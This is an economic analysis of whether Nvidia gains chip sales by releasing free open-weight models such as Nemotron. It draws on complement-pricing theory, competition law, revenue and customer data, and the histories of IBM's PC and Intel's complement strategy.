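In the original example, the closed developer had a monopoly and could charge 33.3, but real developers have competitors. If competition has brought the model's price down to m, the chip maker charges half of what remains, (100 − m)/2, and earns the square of that number.

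| Model's price before the giveaway | Chip maker's profit | Gain if the model becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,389 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 475 |
| 5 | 2,256 | 244 |

The gain therefore depends on how much profit the developers are making. Where cloud companies compete to run the same open-weight model, they make hardly any profit on the model itself, so a free model has little to remove. Closed developers have much larger margins, but they earn them from customers who do not think the free models are good enough. To reduce those margins, a chip maker has to produce a free model that these customers would accept, which is the most expensive kind to make.

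Baldwin and Woodard (2007), in *Competition in Modular Clusters*, study pricing in an industry with several layers, such as chips and software, and several companies in each. More competitors within a layer push prices down, while more separately owned layers push the total price up, for the reason Cournot gave. They find that the two effects can cancel out, so that a large industry charges the same total price as a single monopolist. In that case a free model can still transfer profit from developers to chip makers, but it no longer creates new profit for the two groups to share. They also warn that what helps one company in such an industry often hurts the rest.

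### A second supplier that makes the monopolist poorer

In the cases discussed so far, competition among models reduces the benefit of giving one away but does not leave the chip maker worse off. In *Competing Complements*, Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie (2007) found a case in which it can hurt the chip maker. They use the example of Microsoft, which had a monopoly in operating systems, and two processor makers, Intel and AMD. The roles can also be reversed, they note, with Intel as the monopolist and Windows and Linux as the competing complements. A chip maker whose customers choose between closed and free models is in the same position as Intel in the reversed example.

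Their assumptions are strict:

- One company is the only supplier of its component, and two companies supply the other. Neither component is any use alone.
- Every buyer wants at most one pair and prefers the same version. A pair with the weaker version is worth a fraction f of a pair with the better one, and f is the same for everybody.
- Buyers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to a maximum.
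- All three companies set their prices at the same time, and none can enter another's market.
- If the weaker supplier cannot sell anything, it offers its product at cost.

When production costs nothing, a poor second supplier, with f of 4/9 or less, does not change the prices the other two companies charge. If f is 1, the two versions are identical and competition drives their price to zero. The monopolist's profit then rises from 1/9 to 1/4 in the paper's units, the same as the rise from 1,111 to 2,500 in the pricing example.

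Prices never settle when f is between these values. The monopolist cuts its price so that people start buying the weaker version, and the better supplier cuts its own to win them back. Once the weaker supplier has lost its customers, the monopolist raises its price again, the better supplier follows, and the cycle restarts. The monopolist still does well if the two versions are close. When f is 0.9, it charges about 45 in the units of the pricing example, and the better supplier charges only about 5.

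The monopolist loses only if each sale also brings it income later. Microsoft, for instance, could sell upgrades and Office to people who already had Windows. A company that expects such income will sell cheaply at first to get as many customers as possible. A weak second supplier lets the monopolist reach people who would never pay for the better version, so the monopolist cuts its price further. The better supplier takes advantage of the lower price by charging its customers more.

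Under the paper's formulas, the chip maker can lose quite a lot of profit when a weak model goes on sale alongside a good one. If each chip brings in 16 of later income and the weak model is worth a twentieth of the good one, the chip maker earns 1,495 when only the good model is on sale and at most 1,368 when both are. In that best case, it pays customers about 2 to take each chip, while the owner of the good model raises its price from 39 to 49. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues show that a monopolist may even prefer less later income if that keeps the weak supplier out.

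This example is weaker evidence against free models than it appears, because the weak supplier charges a small price. If that supplier gave its model away, the chip maker could set its own price at zero, sell 100 chips and earn 1,600, which is more than it earned without the weak model. Nvidia's business is also very different from the example, since it makes a large profit when it sells the chip. A company that sold cheap devices and hoped to earn its money from subscriptions would fit the theory better.

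The paper's more useful lesson for Nvidia is that "a little bit" of competition is not enough. The monopolist always prefers a better second supplier, and most of the benefit comes when the two versions are nearly equal. The monopolist doesn't have to make the second version itself. When Intel wanted Windows to support MMX, its new instructions for sound and video, Microsoft agreed only after Intel licensed MMX to AMD for free. Nvidia could similarly help the best existing open-weight models run well on its chips, which costs far less than training a new model.

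### Developers' fear of a squeeze

A chip maker that releases free models competes with some of its own customers, the developers of closed models. These developers spend heavily on research in the hope of charging for the result, and a good free model limits what they can charge. If they expect this, they may not do the research.

Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, analyse this problem for a monopolist whose product needs a complement that other companies also make. In their basic model, all buyers place the same value on a given system. The makers of the complement first invest in improving it and then set their prices. The monopolist then sets the price of its own component and takes all the remaining value.

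Suppose, for example, that a system is worth 100 with a basic model. The best developer's model adds 30 and the runner-up's adds 10. The best developer can charge 20, the difference between them, and the chip maker charges the remaining 110. Now suppose the chip maker develops a model that adds 25 and offers it at cost. The best developer can then charge only 5, and the chip maker can charge 125. The chip maker gains 15 of profit at the developer's expense, even though no customer uses its model.

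Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. The chip maker might also use a price squeeze, for example by setting a high chip price first, so that developers must charge very little to sell anything. In an exclusionary squeeze, the chip maker threatens to cut off a developer's access to its component unless the developer agrees to a low price. All three are profitable once the developer has spent its money. In the extreme case, the developer expects to keep nothing, so independent research stops.

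In one of the paper's examples, an acquisition helps the chip maker but harms the industry as a whole. With the cost parameter set at one half, two independent developers each invest enough to have a one-in-three chance of success. If the chip maker buys one of them, it invests more in that developer and raises its chance to one in two. The other developer invests less, and its chance falls to one in four. The merged company earns about 12% more than its two parts did separately, but the expected value of the industry's work, after research costs, falls by about 6%.

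The chip maker may eventually lose from this too, because it needs good models to sell its chips. It would then like to promise developers that it will leave them a profit. But Farrell and Katz assume that nobody could enforce such a contract. Gawer and Henderson, who studied Intel's attempts to reassure its partners, say the promise is especially hard to believe from a company that already sells its own complements. Nvidia is in that position with Nemotron.

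Farrell and Katz leave out closed developers' option to use chips from companies other than Nvidia or to use their own, as Anthropic and Google already do. A developer that fears Nvidia may therefore keep up its research but move the work to other hardware, reducing the share Nvidia captures.

Nvidia's partners show some signs of mistrust. According to Zhang, SemiAnalysis heard that members of the Nemotron Coalition were holding back their best ideas, data and tests. A company worried about a squeeze would behave this way, but the members also compete with each other and might keep secrets from any shared project.

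In Farrell and Katz's model, a monopolist often gains by helping independent developers, because it can raise its own price when their products improve. They therefore do not think it will usually want to harm those developers. They also find that a company gets no benefit from having the third-best product, since only the second-best product limits what the leader can charge. If Kimi K3 is the best free model and Nemotron is behind it, Nemotron does not limit what anyone can charge. It would begin to threaten closed developers at about the point where it became useful to Nvidia.

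They do mention that the monopolist might prefer to weaken its partners if making the complement could lead a company into the monopolist's own market. Google already makes both models and chips, so Nvidia has reason to worry about this.

### Ties between free models and Nvidia's chips

However, Nvidia can design a free model to work best on its own hardware and so increase its captured share. It can do this mainly through the format of the model's numbers, the software that runs the model and the licence.

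Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra mostly in NVFP4, its own 4-bit number format, so the weights are accurate at that size from the start. This saves memory, which is an incentive to choose a chip that handles NVFP4 well.

But the format is easy to get around. Nvidia also publishes weights in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and in an 8-bit format, according to its Nemotron fact sheet, *LLM Info* (2026). Other people can convert the files too. Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* is a version of a Nemotron model for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers, and the instructions cover Macs, which now use Apple's processors. A converted model may be slower or less accurate, so the format still gives Nvidia an advantage.

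Software probably ties users to Nvidia more firmly. Nvidia lists only its own GPUs as supported hardware for Nemotron and supplies detailed instructions for running each model on them. It also sells ready-made packages called NIM, which Verdict says are intended for Nvidia-accelerated infrastructure. A company that builds its systems around NIM would have to replace part of those systems if it switched to another company's chips.

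NIM is optional, however, and it is the only part of the arrangement that costs money. A licence costs $4,500 per GPU per year. The same weights are free to use in commercial products and work with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang, so a customer with good engineers can run the model without NIM. Other customers are more likely to pay for NIM or to rent the model from one of the 18 outside hosting companies that Nvidia lists.

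The licences for Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly restrict hardware. Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026), which covers one of the Nemotron 3 models, gives users a permanent, free right to copy, change and redistribute it. That right ends if they sue somebody for patent or copyright infringement over the model, but they can run it on any chips. Nemotron 3 Super came out under a different licence, which also ends if a user removes the safety guardrails without replacing them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Source Speed Demon*. The largest model and the 3.5 series now use a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation.

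Nvidia is much stricter about some of its training data. Under its data agreement, companies may use the main pre-training collections only to train their own AI systems and may not pass them on. Nvidia can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and companies then have two weeks to delete every copy. This could make a company that trains its own models dependent on Nvidia's goodwill, but it does not affect people who only run Nemotron.

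Nvidia could license Nemotron to run only on its chips, but restrictions also make a free model less attractive. Suppose an unrestricted model is as good as the closed one and gives Nvidia half of the extra demand, for a gain of 694. A restricted model might raise that share to 80%, but if it also lowered the top valuation from 100 to 85 because buyers disliked being tied to one supplier, the gain would be only 556. Customers who can download Kimi K3 instead would probably not accept much restriction, so Nvidia would first need a model clearly better than the other free ones.

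### Tying under competition law

Competition law would also become relevant. Tying means refusing to supply one product unless the customer takes another. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), tying is automatically illegal only under certain conditions, including that the two products are separate and that the seller has market power over the first. *Illinois Tool Works v. Independent Ink* (2006) concerned a company that required buyers of its patented printheads to use its ink. The Court held that a patent does not by itself prove market power.

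If Nemotron's licence required customers to run the model on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have a fairly good defence against a tying claim, because customers can choose from many other models and Nemotron is not the best of them. Nvidia would face more legal risk if it refused to sell chips to customers who did not take its models or software, because it has much more market power in chips.

Making two products work especially well together is harder to challenge. In the US case against Microsoft, an appeals court ruled in 2001 that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of combining other software with an operating system rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Under that approach, Nvidia could defend NVFP4 by pointing to the memory it saves.

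European law is stricter with dominant companies. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld a decision against Microsoft for selling Windows only with its media player included, even though customers paid nothing for the player. Nvidia therefore could not defend a tie by arguing that Nemotron is free. A European regulator would still have to show that Nvidia was dominant in chips and that the tie was likely to shut out competitors. That would be difficult while customers can download the weights separately and run them on other hardware.

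## Evidence on whether free models have raised chip sales

Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled between January 2025 and October 2026, while open-weight models became much better and more popular. It is hard to tell how much the models contributed to the sales, because closed developers and cloud companies were also buying huge numbers of chips. Free models can raise Nvidia's sales only if customers use them, enough of the work runs on Nvidia's hardware, and that work is new or comes from other companies' chips. Public data covers some of these conditions much better than others.

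### Use of open-weight models

The most detailed study of usage, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), analysed OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models through one connection. It combined OpenRouter's records of prices and tokens with scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, two websites that compare models.

The study found that closed models handled 80% of tokens in an average month and collected more than 95% of the revenue. Their share of revenue was larger because they cost about six times as much per token. If 80 tokens sell for $6 each and 20 sell for $1 each, the cheaper tokens bring in only 4% of the total. For the higher price, customers got models that scored only about 10% higher on the main benchmarks, and open-weight models usually caught up within three to six months.

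Some customers chose a closed model that was both more expensive and worse than an available open-weight one. Nagle and Yue calculated that if all of them had switched, OpenRouter's customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Extending the calculation to the whole market requires a guess at its size, and the three estimates they used ranged from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. Their preferred figure for the total saving is $24.8 billion.

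The study cannot explain why customers passed up these savings. They may have found switching inconvenient, trusted a familiar brand or wanted to avoid foreign models, and benchmarks may miss qualities they value. Whatever the reason, many customers in 2025 ignored good free models, so another one might not have changed their minds.

OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied. Their data leaves out chatbot subscriptions and any model that runs on a customer's own machines. The second omission is serious here because Nvidia hopes to gain customers like a hospital that buys servers to run a free model.

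Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter, producing 69.1% of the tokens from named models by mid-2026, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Spending has probably shifted less. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, they would account for about 73% of spending. At the July 2026 price gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, their share would be about 84%.

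Tunguz warns that OpenRouter covers only part of the AI economy. Its users can compare prices every day and switch quickly, so they probably move to cheap models sooner than companies with one supplier and a long contract.

Token counts are also a poor guide to chip use, because a token from Nemotron 3 Ultra takes roughly 17 times as much computation as one from Nemotron 3 Nano. Download counts are even worse, because one person may try a model once on an old computer and delete it, while a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

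### Cheaper tokens and total computing

Customers who only replace a closed model with a free one may need no more computing than before. Total computing grows when lower prices lead people to use AI more. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign.

The simplest assumption for a large price cut is that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. A 90% cut then multiplies use by 10^e. Customers pay a tenth as much for each token, so total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold, which requires e to be above 1.

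| Elasticity | Use after a 90% price cut | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | −68% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | −37% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | 0 |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as much | +58% |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as much | +216% |

A chip maker can gain even when customers' total spending falls. Suppose a million tokens cost $10, of which $1 pays for hardware and $9 goes to the model's owner. With a free model, customers pay only the same $1 for hardware. If their use then triples, their total spending falls from $10 to $3, but spending on hardware rises from $1 to $3.

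If the price instead falls because better chips or software produce ten times as many tokens from the same hardware, three times as much use would need only 30% of the hardware. DeepSeek's models are both free and efficient, so they raise demand for chips by encouraging use and lower it by needing less hardware per token.

Efficiency can improve very quickly. Bao cites Nvidia's claim that combined software improvements raised output from its hardware by as much as 20 times. After a 20-fold improvement, customers would need to use 20 times as many tokens just to keep the same machines busy.

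The elasticity is hard to estimate from actual prices because the models keep changing. GLM-5.2 cost about twice as much per token in July 2026 as DeepSeek R1 had 18 months earlier. Among closed models, the price of a million output tokens fell from $60 for o1-preview to $10 for GPT-5, then rose to $50 for Claude Fable 5. The newer models can do much more, so a given level of ability has become cheaper even though the best models have not. If customers buy more tokens at $50 than they used to at $10, they are responding to better quality, so a simple comparison of prices and quantities would be misleading.

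Estimates of spending on inference also disagree. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* cites a Gartner forecast that spending in 2026 will be $23.3 billion on inference and $19.9 billion on training, which would put inference ahead for the first time. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter alone was $107.6 billion, about two and a half times Gartner's total for the year, so Gartner is evidently counting a narrow category. Its inference forecast for 2026 is also lower than all three market estimates that Nagle and Yue used for 2025. Inference may be overtaking training, as Gartner forecasts, but Gartner's figures do not measure how much computing customers buy.

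GPU rental prices can also be a misleading measure of demand. Martindale reports that the recent fall in Asia followed American action to close smuggling routes to China, so it may not reflect weak demand.

### Nvidia's revenue after DeepSeek

In January 2025, investors feared that a free model would hurt Nvidia. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, soon after reporting a very low training cost for an earlier model. If developers could build a strong model with so little computing, they might need fewer chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

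Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended that month and has grown in every quarter since. It reached $68.1 billion a year later and $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, which will be a week longer than usual, according to secwatch.observer.

Investors who expected R1 to reduce chip sales quickly were therefore wrong. But these figures do not show whether R1 raised or lowered Nvidia's sales, because cloud companies and developers of closed models had their own reasons to expand. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2025.

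Shortages make the effect harder to see. In its report for the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia said it was "experiencing certain supply constraints". When a company can already sell everything it makes, extra demand does not raise sales in that quarter. It may appear first in Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia clearly expects to sell many more chips, but these totals don't show how many are for open-weight models and how many are for closed ones.

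### The chips that run open-weight models

The Information estimated in June 2026 that Nvidia had 74% of the inference market, up from 66% a year earlier, according to The Daily Upside. Open-weight models were gaining users on OpenRouter at about the same time, which is what Nvidia would hope to see. But the estimate also covers closed models, and Nvidia might have gained share because it could deliver more chips than its competitors.

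Evidence on open-weight models alone is patchy, because hosting companies rarely publish how many tokens they produce on each make of chip. Some certainly use other hardware. Nagle and Yue list Groq and Cerebras among the companies that run open-weight models for customers, and both built their services on chips they designed. In China, Huawei and the hosting company SiliconFlow began offering R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips less than two weeks after DeepSeek released it.

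Nvidia may gain very little from free models inside China, even though Chinese companies make many of the best ones. In its forecast for the January 2027 quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. It still sold $7.9 billion of products to companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong in the July 2026 quarter, but that figure covers everything those companies bought, and they may have installed some of it in other countries.

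The largest known AI workloads on non-Nvidia chips are for closed models, such as Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Gemini on Google's TPUs. A free model could therefore help Nvidia even if total computing stayed the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose Nvidia's chips did half of the work for closed models and 80% of the work for open-weight ones. If customers moved 100 units of work from closed to open-weight models, Nvidia would gain 30 units. Nvidia would lose from the same switch if its chips did a smaller share of the work for open-weight models than for closed ones.

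### Changes in Nvidia's customer mix

If free models are creating many new buyers, Nvidia should depend less on its largest customers. Its filing for the July 2026 quarter seems to show a sharp drop in that dependence. Only one direct customer supplied more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, whereas three together supplied 54% in the April quarter. In the quarter to October 2025, four direct customers supplied 61%, according to *"Blackwell Sales Are Off the Charts" for Nvidia*.

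The table compares these customers with Nvidia's split of data-centre revenue between hyperscale companies and everyone else. The revenue figures for earlier quarters reflect Nvidia's later reclassification, and the October 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates it reported a year later.

| Quarter to | Hyperscale revenue | Other data-centre revenue | Others' share | Largest direct customers, share of all revenue |
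|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $22.3bn | $16.9bn | 43% | 16%, 14% |
| July 2025 | $24.2bn | $16.9bn | 41% | 23%, 16% |
| October 2025 | $35.1bn | $16.1bn | 31% | 22%, 15%, 13%, 11% |
| April 2026 | $43.1bn | $32.2bn | 43% | 21%, 17%, 16% |
| July 2026 | $48.7bn | $40.3bn | 45% | 16% |
| October 2026 | $60.1bn | $47.5bn | 44% | – |

The drop from 54% to 16% overstates the change, because a customer leaves the list when its share falls below 10%. Over the first half of the financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, together about $78 billion. If they were the same three as in the April quarter, they spent about $44 billion in that quarter and about $34 billion in the July quarter, or roughly 35% of Nvidia's July-quarter sales. Two of them would then have fallen just below 10%.

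EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) warns that the quarterly and half-year figures do not identify which customer is which. But the April figures fit this explanation closely, so the true fall was probably from 54% to about 35%.

Even that fall may partly reflect a change in who builds the servers. Between the April and July quarters, Nvidia's sales to direct customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while sales to those based in the United States fell slightly. Many of the Taiwanese companies make servers for other companies. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If an American cloud company starts ordering through several Taiwanese manufacturers, Nvidia's sales are spread across more direct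 customers even though the same company is using the chips.

The split between hyperscale companies and other buyers is no clearer as evidence. Other buyers' share of data-centre revenue rose from 31% to 44% in the year to October 2026, but it had been 43% in April 2025. Both groups nearly tripled their purchases between April 2025 and October 2026.

The evidence from shorter periods is mixed. Tunguz, in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, noted that hyperscale sales grew by 13% in the July quarter, while sales to everyone else grew by 25%. In the next quarter, hyperscale sales grew by about 23% and sales to everyone else by 18%.

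The second group also includes some very large buyers. Nvidia later reclassified one of them as hyperscale, and that company had bought about $5 billion of equipment in the April quarter.

Nvidia has also been helping customers pay for its hardware. It has promised to rent computing from some AI cloud companies that buy from it, and they can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. These promises totaled $36 billion at the end of July. Tunguz calculates that customers were taking about 60 days to pay, up from 45, and Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in companies connected with its business. Some of the growth among smaller customers may therefore come from Nvidia's financial help rather than its free models.

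Developers of closed models also receive help. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with a site in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease data centres for 20 years.

A broader customer base is not always safer. The analyst Dave Novosel told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's dependence on a few buyers was a significant risk, but that those buyers had plenty of cash. A new customer that needs Nvidia's credit is more likely to run out of money, though it may be less likely to demand a discount.

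### A comparison that could isolate the effect

Nvidia's revenue grew by $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters, so the roughly $7 billion a year of extra sales that might cover the cost of its open models would not be noticeable in its total revenue.

Researchers would learn more by tracking how much individual customers spend on chips, both bought and rented. They could compare companies that adopt a free model with similar companies that do not, before and after adoption, using a method economists call difference-in-differences. If the adopters' average spending rose from $10 million to $16 million while the other group's rose from $10 million to $14 million, the estimated effect would be $2 million, because the adopters would probably have spent $4 million more anyway.

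The method fails if the groups had different plans from the start. A company that has already approved a large AI project may download a model and order chips in the same month, even if the model did not cause the order. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing organisations that refuse Chinese models with similar ones that accept them. A much better Nemotron model would give the first group a new option, while the second group could already use Kimi K3. If chip spending then rose faster in the first group, Nemotron would be a likely cause, provided no other good American model came out at the same time. The comparison would also test whether Nvidia gains anything from making its own model when free Chinese ones exist.

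The researchers would need to know whose chips each company used and how its former AI provider's computing needs changed. A bank that stops using Claude might spend $2 million on Nvidia servers, while Anthropic needs $1.5 million less computing. If Anthropic would have used Nvidia's chips for that work, Nvidia's net gain is only $500,000.

The comparison should also last for several years. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to study why developers publish their models. It estimated that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must have been counting mainly on later gains. The study did not cover chip sales, but if Nvidia's returns come as slowly, a test of only two or three quarters would miss most of them.

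Nvidia may soon be able to do much of this work itself. It has its sales records, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which has records of model downloads. It would still need help from server manufacturers and cloud companies to find out who used many of its chips.

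## What happened when earlier computer companies made complements cheap

Nvidia's free models are too new for anyone to separate their effect from the rest of its growth. Earlier computer companies also tried to make complements cheap, and in most of those cases it is now clear who profited. Cheap complements increased sales, but the profit usually went to whichever company controlled the part of the system that customers needed and could not easily get from anyone else.

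### IBM's open computer

By 1980 IBM's corporate customers had started buying personal computers from Apple and others, and IBM wanted to catch up quickly. Bill Lowe, who ran a small IBM laboratory in Florida, promised to produce a personal computer within a year. In interviews published in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts*, he explained that doing it that fast meant using other companies' technology and software. IBM launched its PC in August 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system, DOS, from Microsoft.

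IBM also published detailed instructions for connecting equipment to the machine. Spolsky describes this on Joel on Software as a deliberate attempt to commoditise add-ons, and it worked. Many companies began selling memory cards, hard drives and printers, which made the PC more useful. IBM had expected to sell half a million PCs by 1984 but sold two million. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson point out in *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope* that IBM's PC business would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

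IBM had planned for customers to choose among several operating systems, which might have kept any one supplier from becoming too powerful. But *A Survey of the Economic Role of Software Platforms in Computer-Based Industries* (Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee, 2004) reports that one alternative to DOS ran very slowly. The other did not arrive until 1982 and cost $240, compared with $40 for DOS.

The contract with Microsoft also gave IBM very little control. *The IBM PC, Part 3* (2012) recounts that IBM's negotiator, Jack Sams, wanted Microsoft to be responsible for the software and liked a plan to license it from Microsoft rather than buy it. Bill Gates told PBS that IBM paid a fixed fee of about $80,000, with no royalty, and had no say over licences to other companies. That fee comes to 4 cents per PC over the first two million PCs, though IBM paid some more for special work. Microsoft had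 bought the original version of DOS for $50,000, and later charged up to $50 for each PC that used the system.

IBM therefore got its most important complement almost for nothing, but so much of the PC came from other suppliers that competitors could build nearly the same machine. The only important part that belonged to IBM was a chip called the ROM-BIOS, whose code connected the hardware to the software. Copyright protected the code but not what it did, so Compaq had one group of engineers study the chip and record exactly how it behaved. A second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new version from that description. The work took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. Compaq sold 47,000 computers in its first year, and other manufacturers could soon buy a compatible chip ready-made.

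IBM tried to regain control in the second half of the 1980s with Micro Channel, a proprietary design for connecting parts inside the PC. IBM demanded large licence fees for it, so most manufacturers kept using the old design. By the end of the decade, according to Evans and colleagues, IBM had quietly given up on Micro Channel and Compaq had become the largest PC maker.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues give an idea of where the profit went. In 2004 Intel and Microsoft had net profits of more than $15 billion from everything they sold, while the three largest PC makers, Dell, HP and IBM, made roughly $2.5 billion from PCs. IBM lost $965 million on its PCs between 2001 and 2004.

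Bresnahan and colleagues argue that buying the operating system and processor from other companies allowed IBM to enter the PC market in time, so they disagree with the many people who think IBM should have made both itself. They blame IBM's loss of leadership in PC design on conflict inside the company. IBM at first gave the PC division so much independence that any senior manager with an objection had to travel to headquarters at once to defend it, and for a year nobody did. But the division shared IBM's reputation with the mainframe business, which sold large computers to cautious corporate customers. The public failure of the PCjr, a cheap home model, embarrassed the whole company. IBM ended the division's independence in early 1985, and from 1986 other manufacturers led in PC design.

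Better management might have kept IBM ahead for longer, as Intel stayed ahead of companies that copied its processors. But IBM would still have been competing with companies that used the same operating system and processor.

A free AI model has the same weakness that DOS had for IBM, since competitors get it on the same terms. However, Nvidia is more like Intel than IBM because it makes the processor. Nvidia would be in IBM's position if customers could replace its chips as easily as they replaced an IBM PC with a Compaq.

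AI models also become outdated much faster than DOS did. People bought and wrote programs for DOS, and those programs kept them using it for years. Leading AI models have been overtaken within about 18 months, and many customers can switch to another. A supplier that gives models away therefore has to keep paying to train new ones, but a model developer will also find it harder to do to Nvidia what Microsoft did to IBM.

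### Intel's two jobs

Intel made the scarce part, but people had little reason to replace a working computer unless new software needed a faster processor. Gerald Holzhammer, who directed the Intel Architecture Lab, told Gawer and Henderson that Intel was spending billions of dollars on factories and already had 80% to 90% of the market, so it could grow only by "growing the entire pie". To do that, it needed other companies to invent new uses for PCs.

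Gawer and Henderson conducted 72 interviews with Intel managers and studied 27 projects from 1990 to 2004 that affected complements. Managers called increasing demand for processors "Job 1" and building profitable businesses in the complements "Job 2".

The two jobs often conflicted. For example, Intel helped develop software that let a PC play DVDs without extra hardware. Job 1 meant sharing the software with as many companies as possible, perhaps for a small royalty, while Job 2 meant selling it to PC makers and keeping it from competitors.

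Intel was most active in what Gawer and Henderson call connectors, the products and standards that link a processor to the rest of the system. In the early 1990s it designed PCI, a data pathway inside the PC that was five times faster than before. Intel first left other companies to make the chipsets, or supporting chips, that used PCI. They were slow and had trouble following the design, which delayed sales of Intel's new Pentium processor. Intel then started making chipsets in large numbers itself to end the delays.

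The pattern is clear in Gawer and Henderson's figures for all 27 projects:

| Type of market | Projects | Intel entered | Intel shared its intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Other complements and consumer products | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The five entries in the bottom row were businesses such as toys and music players, which Intel tried around the time of the internet boom and soon closed. Otherwise Intel entered only connector markets and left applications to other companies. "We don't know how to do video games, so forget it," said Claude Leglise, who managed relations with software developers.

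Those developers had reason to fear that Intel would later enter their markets and squeeze them, as Farrell and Katz describe. Gawer and Henderson think Intel tried to reassure them through its organisational structure. The Architecture Lab, which developed most of the shared technology, was a cost centre, with a budget but no products to sell and no profit target. Intel judged it by how much it helped the industry and raised demand for processors.

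For example, the lab gave Intel's chipset group its circuit designs for USB, the standard plug for connecting devices to a computer, and gave the same designs to anyone else in the industry. Jim Pappas, who ran the project, said the chipset group was at times "livid" because customers could buy the same technology from a competitor, but he refused to stop sharing the designs. Staff also kept outside companies' confidential plans from Intel's product groups.

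Intel's free designs reassured partners more than a promise would have, because competitors who had the designs limited what Intel could charge. But Intel could have kept its next design to itself, so its partners still had to trust it to some extent.

Intel also gave software companies new processors 6 to 12 months before release and sometimes offered to pay half the cost of a risky project. Leglise would not pay the full cost, because he wanted the developer to have a reason to make the product succeed. He contrasted this with IBM, which was rumoured to have spent $1 billion on programs for its OS/2 operating system. The developers reportedly delivered what IBM had paid for and then had no interest in selling it.

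Intel's worst failure in complements was ProShare, a videoconferencing product that cost it $750 million. Intel set a low price because it wanted video calls to sell processors. Dave Johnson, an engineering manager, recalled that prices fell until neither Intel nor its competitors nor the shops could make money, and several smaller companies left the market. Intel had hurt the companies it wanted to encourage, apparently without meaning to. A free AI model could also hurt the developers its maker wants to encourage, since they cannot compete with it on price.

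Intel's revenue rose from $4.8 billion in 1991 to $33.7 billion in 2000, and its annual profit from $819 million to $10.5 billion. Its work on complements probably helped, but Windows and the internet also increased demand for PCs. Gawer and Henderson interviewed only people at Intel, so they could not tell whether other companies believed Intel's assurances.

Intel was still using complements to sell processors after the period they studied. In slides for a hearing held by American competition authorities, McCrea (2006), an Intel vice-president, explained that the company had to give people in mature markets a reason to upgrade. His example was Centrino, a group of products for mobile computing built around an Intel processor. "Shorter upgrade cycle means more microprocessor sales," he wrote.

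Nvidia's closest equivalents to PCI and USB are CUDA and number formats such as NVFP4, which connect software to its chips and which Nvidia can improve over many years. Nemotron is more like the applications that Intel usually left to others. Nvidia has better reasons to make its own models than Intel had to make video games, since its engineers learn from training them what future chips will need. But Intel's experience suggests that Nvidia would keep developers' trust more easily if its model makers, like the staff of Intel's Architecture Lab, had no profit target and kept partners' secrets from the rest of the company.

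### Conflict between Intel and Microsoft

Intel and Microsoft both gained whenever somebody bought a PC, but their interests did not always align. *Wintel* (Casadesus-Masanell and Yoffie, 2007) shows that two companies in this position still have conflicts over prices, the timing of new releases and who gets more of the profit at each stage of a product's life. Yoffie knew the relationship from Intel's side, as one of its directors.

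Intel and Microsoft conflict over prices because they earn money differently. Intel profits when it sells a processor. Microsoft expects later income from each customer, so it prices Windows low at first, which lets Intel charge more for its processors.

The same difference could explain the conflict over timing. Intel gains most from new software that needs a new computer. Microsoft can also earn money from people who keep their old computers, so it has a reason to support machines that Intel would like those people to replace.

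The two companies also share each other's costs. In Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues' version of Cournot's model, two monopolists who sell complements earn equal profits, before fixed costs, even if one has much higher production costs. In the earlier pricing example, suppose each chip costs 10 to make. The chip maker then charges 40, the model's owner charges 30, and they sell 30 pairs, earning 900 each. If the chip maker cuts its cost to zero, each earns 1,111, so the chip maker receives only half of the increase in their combined profit.

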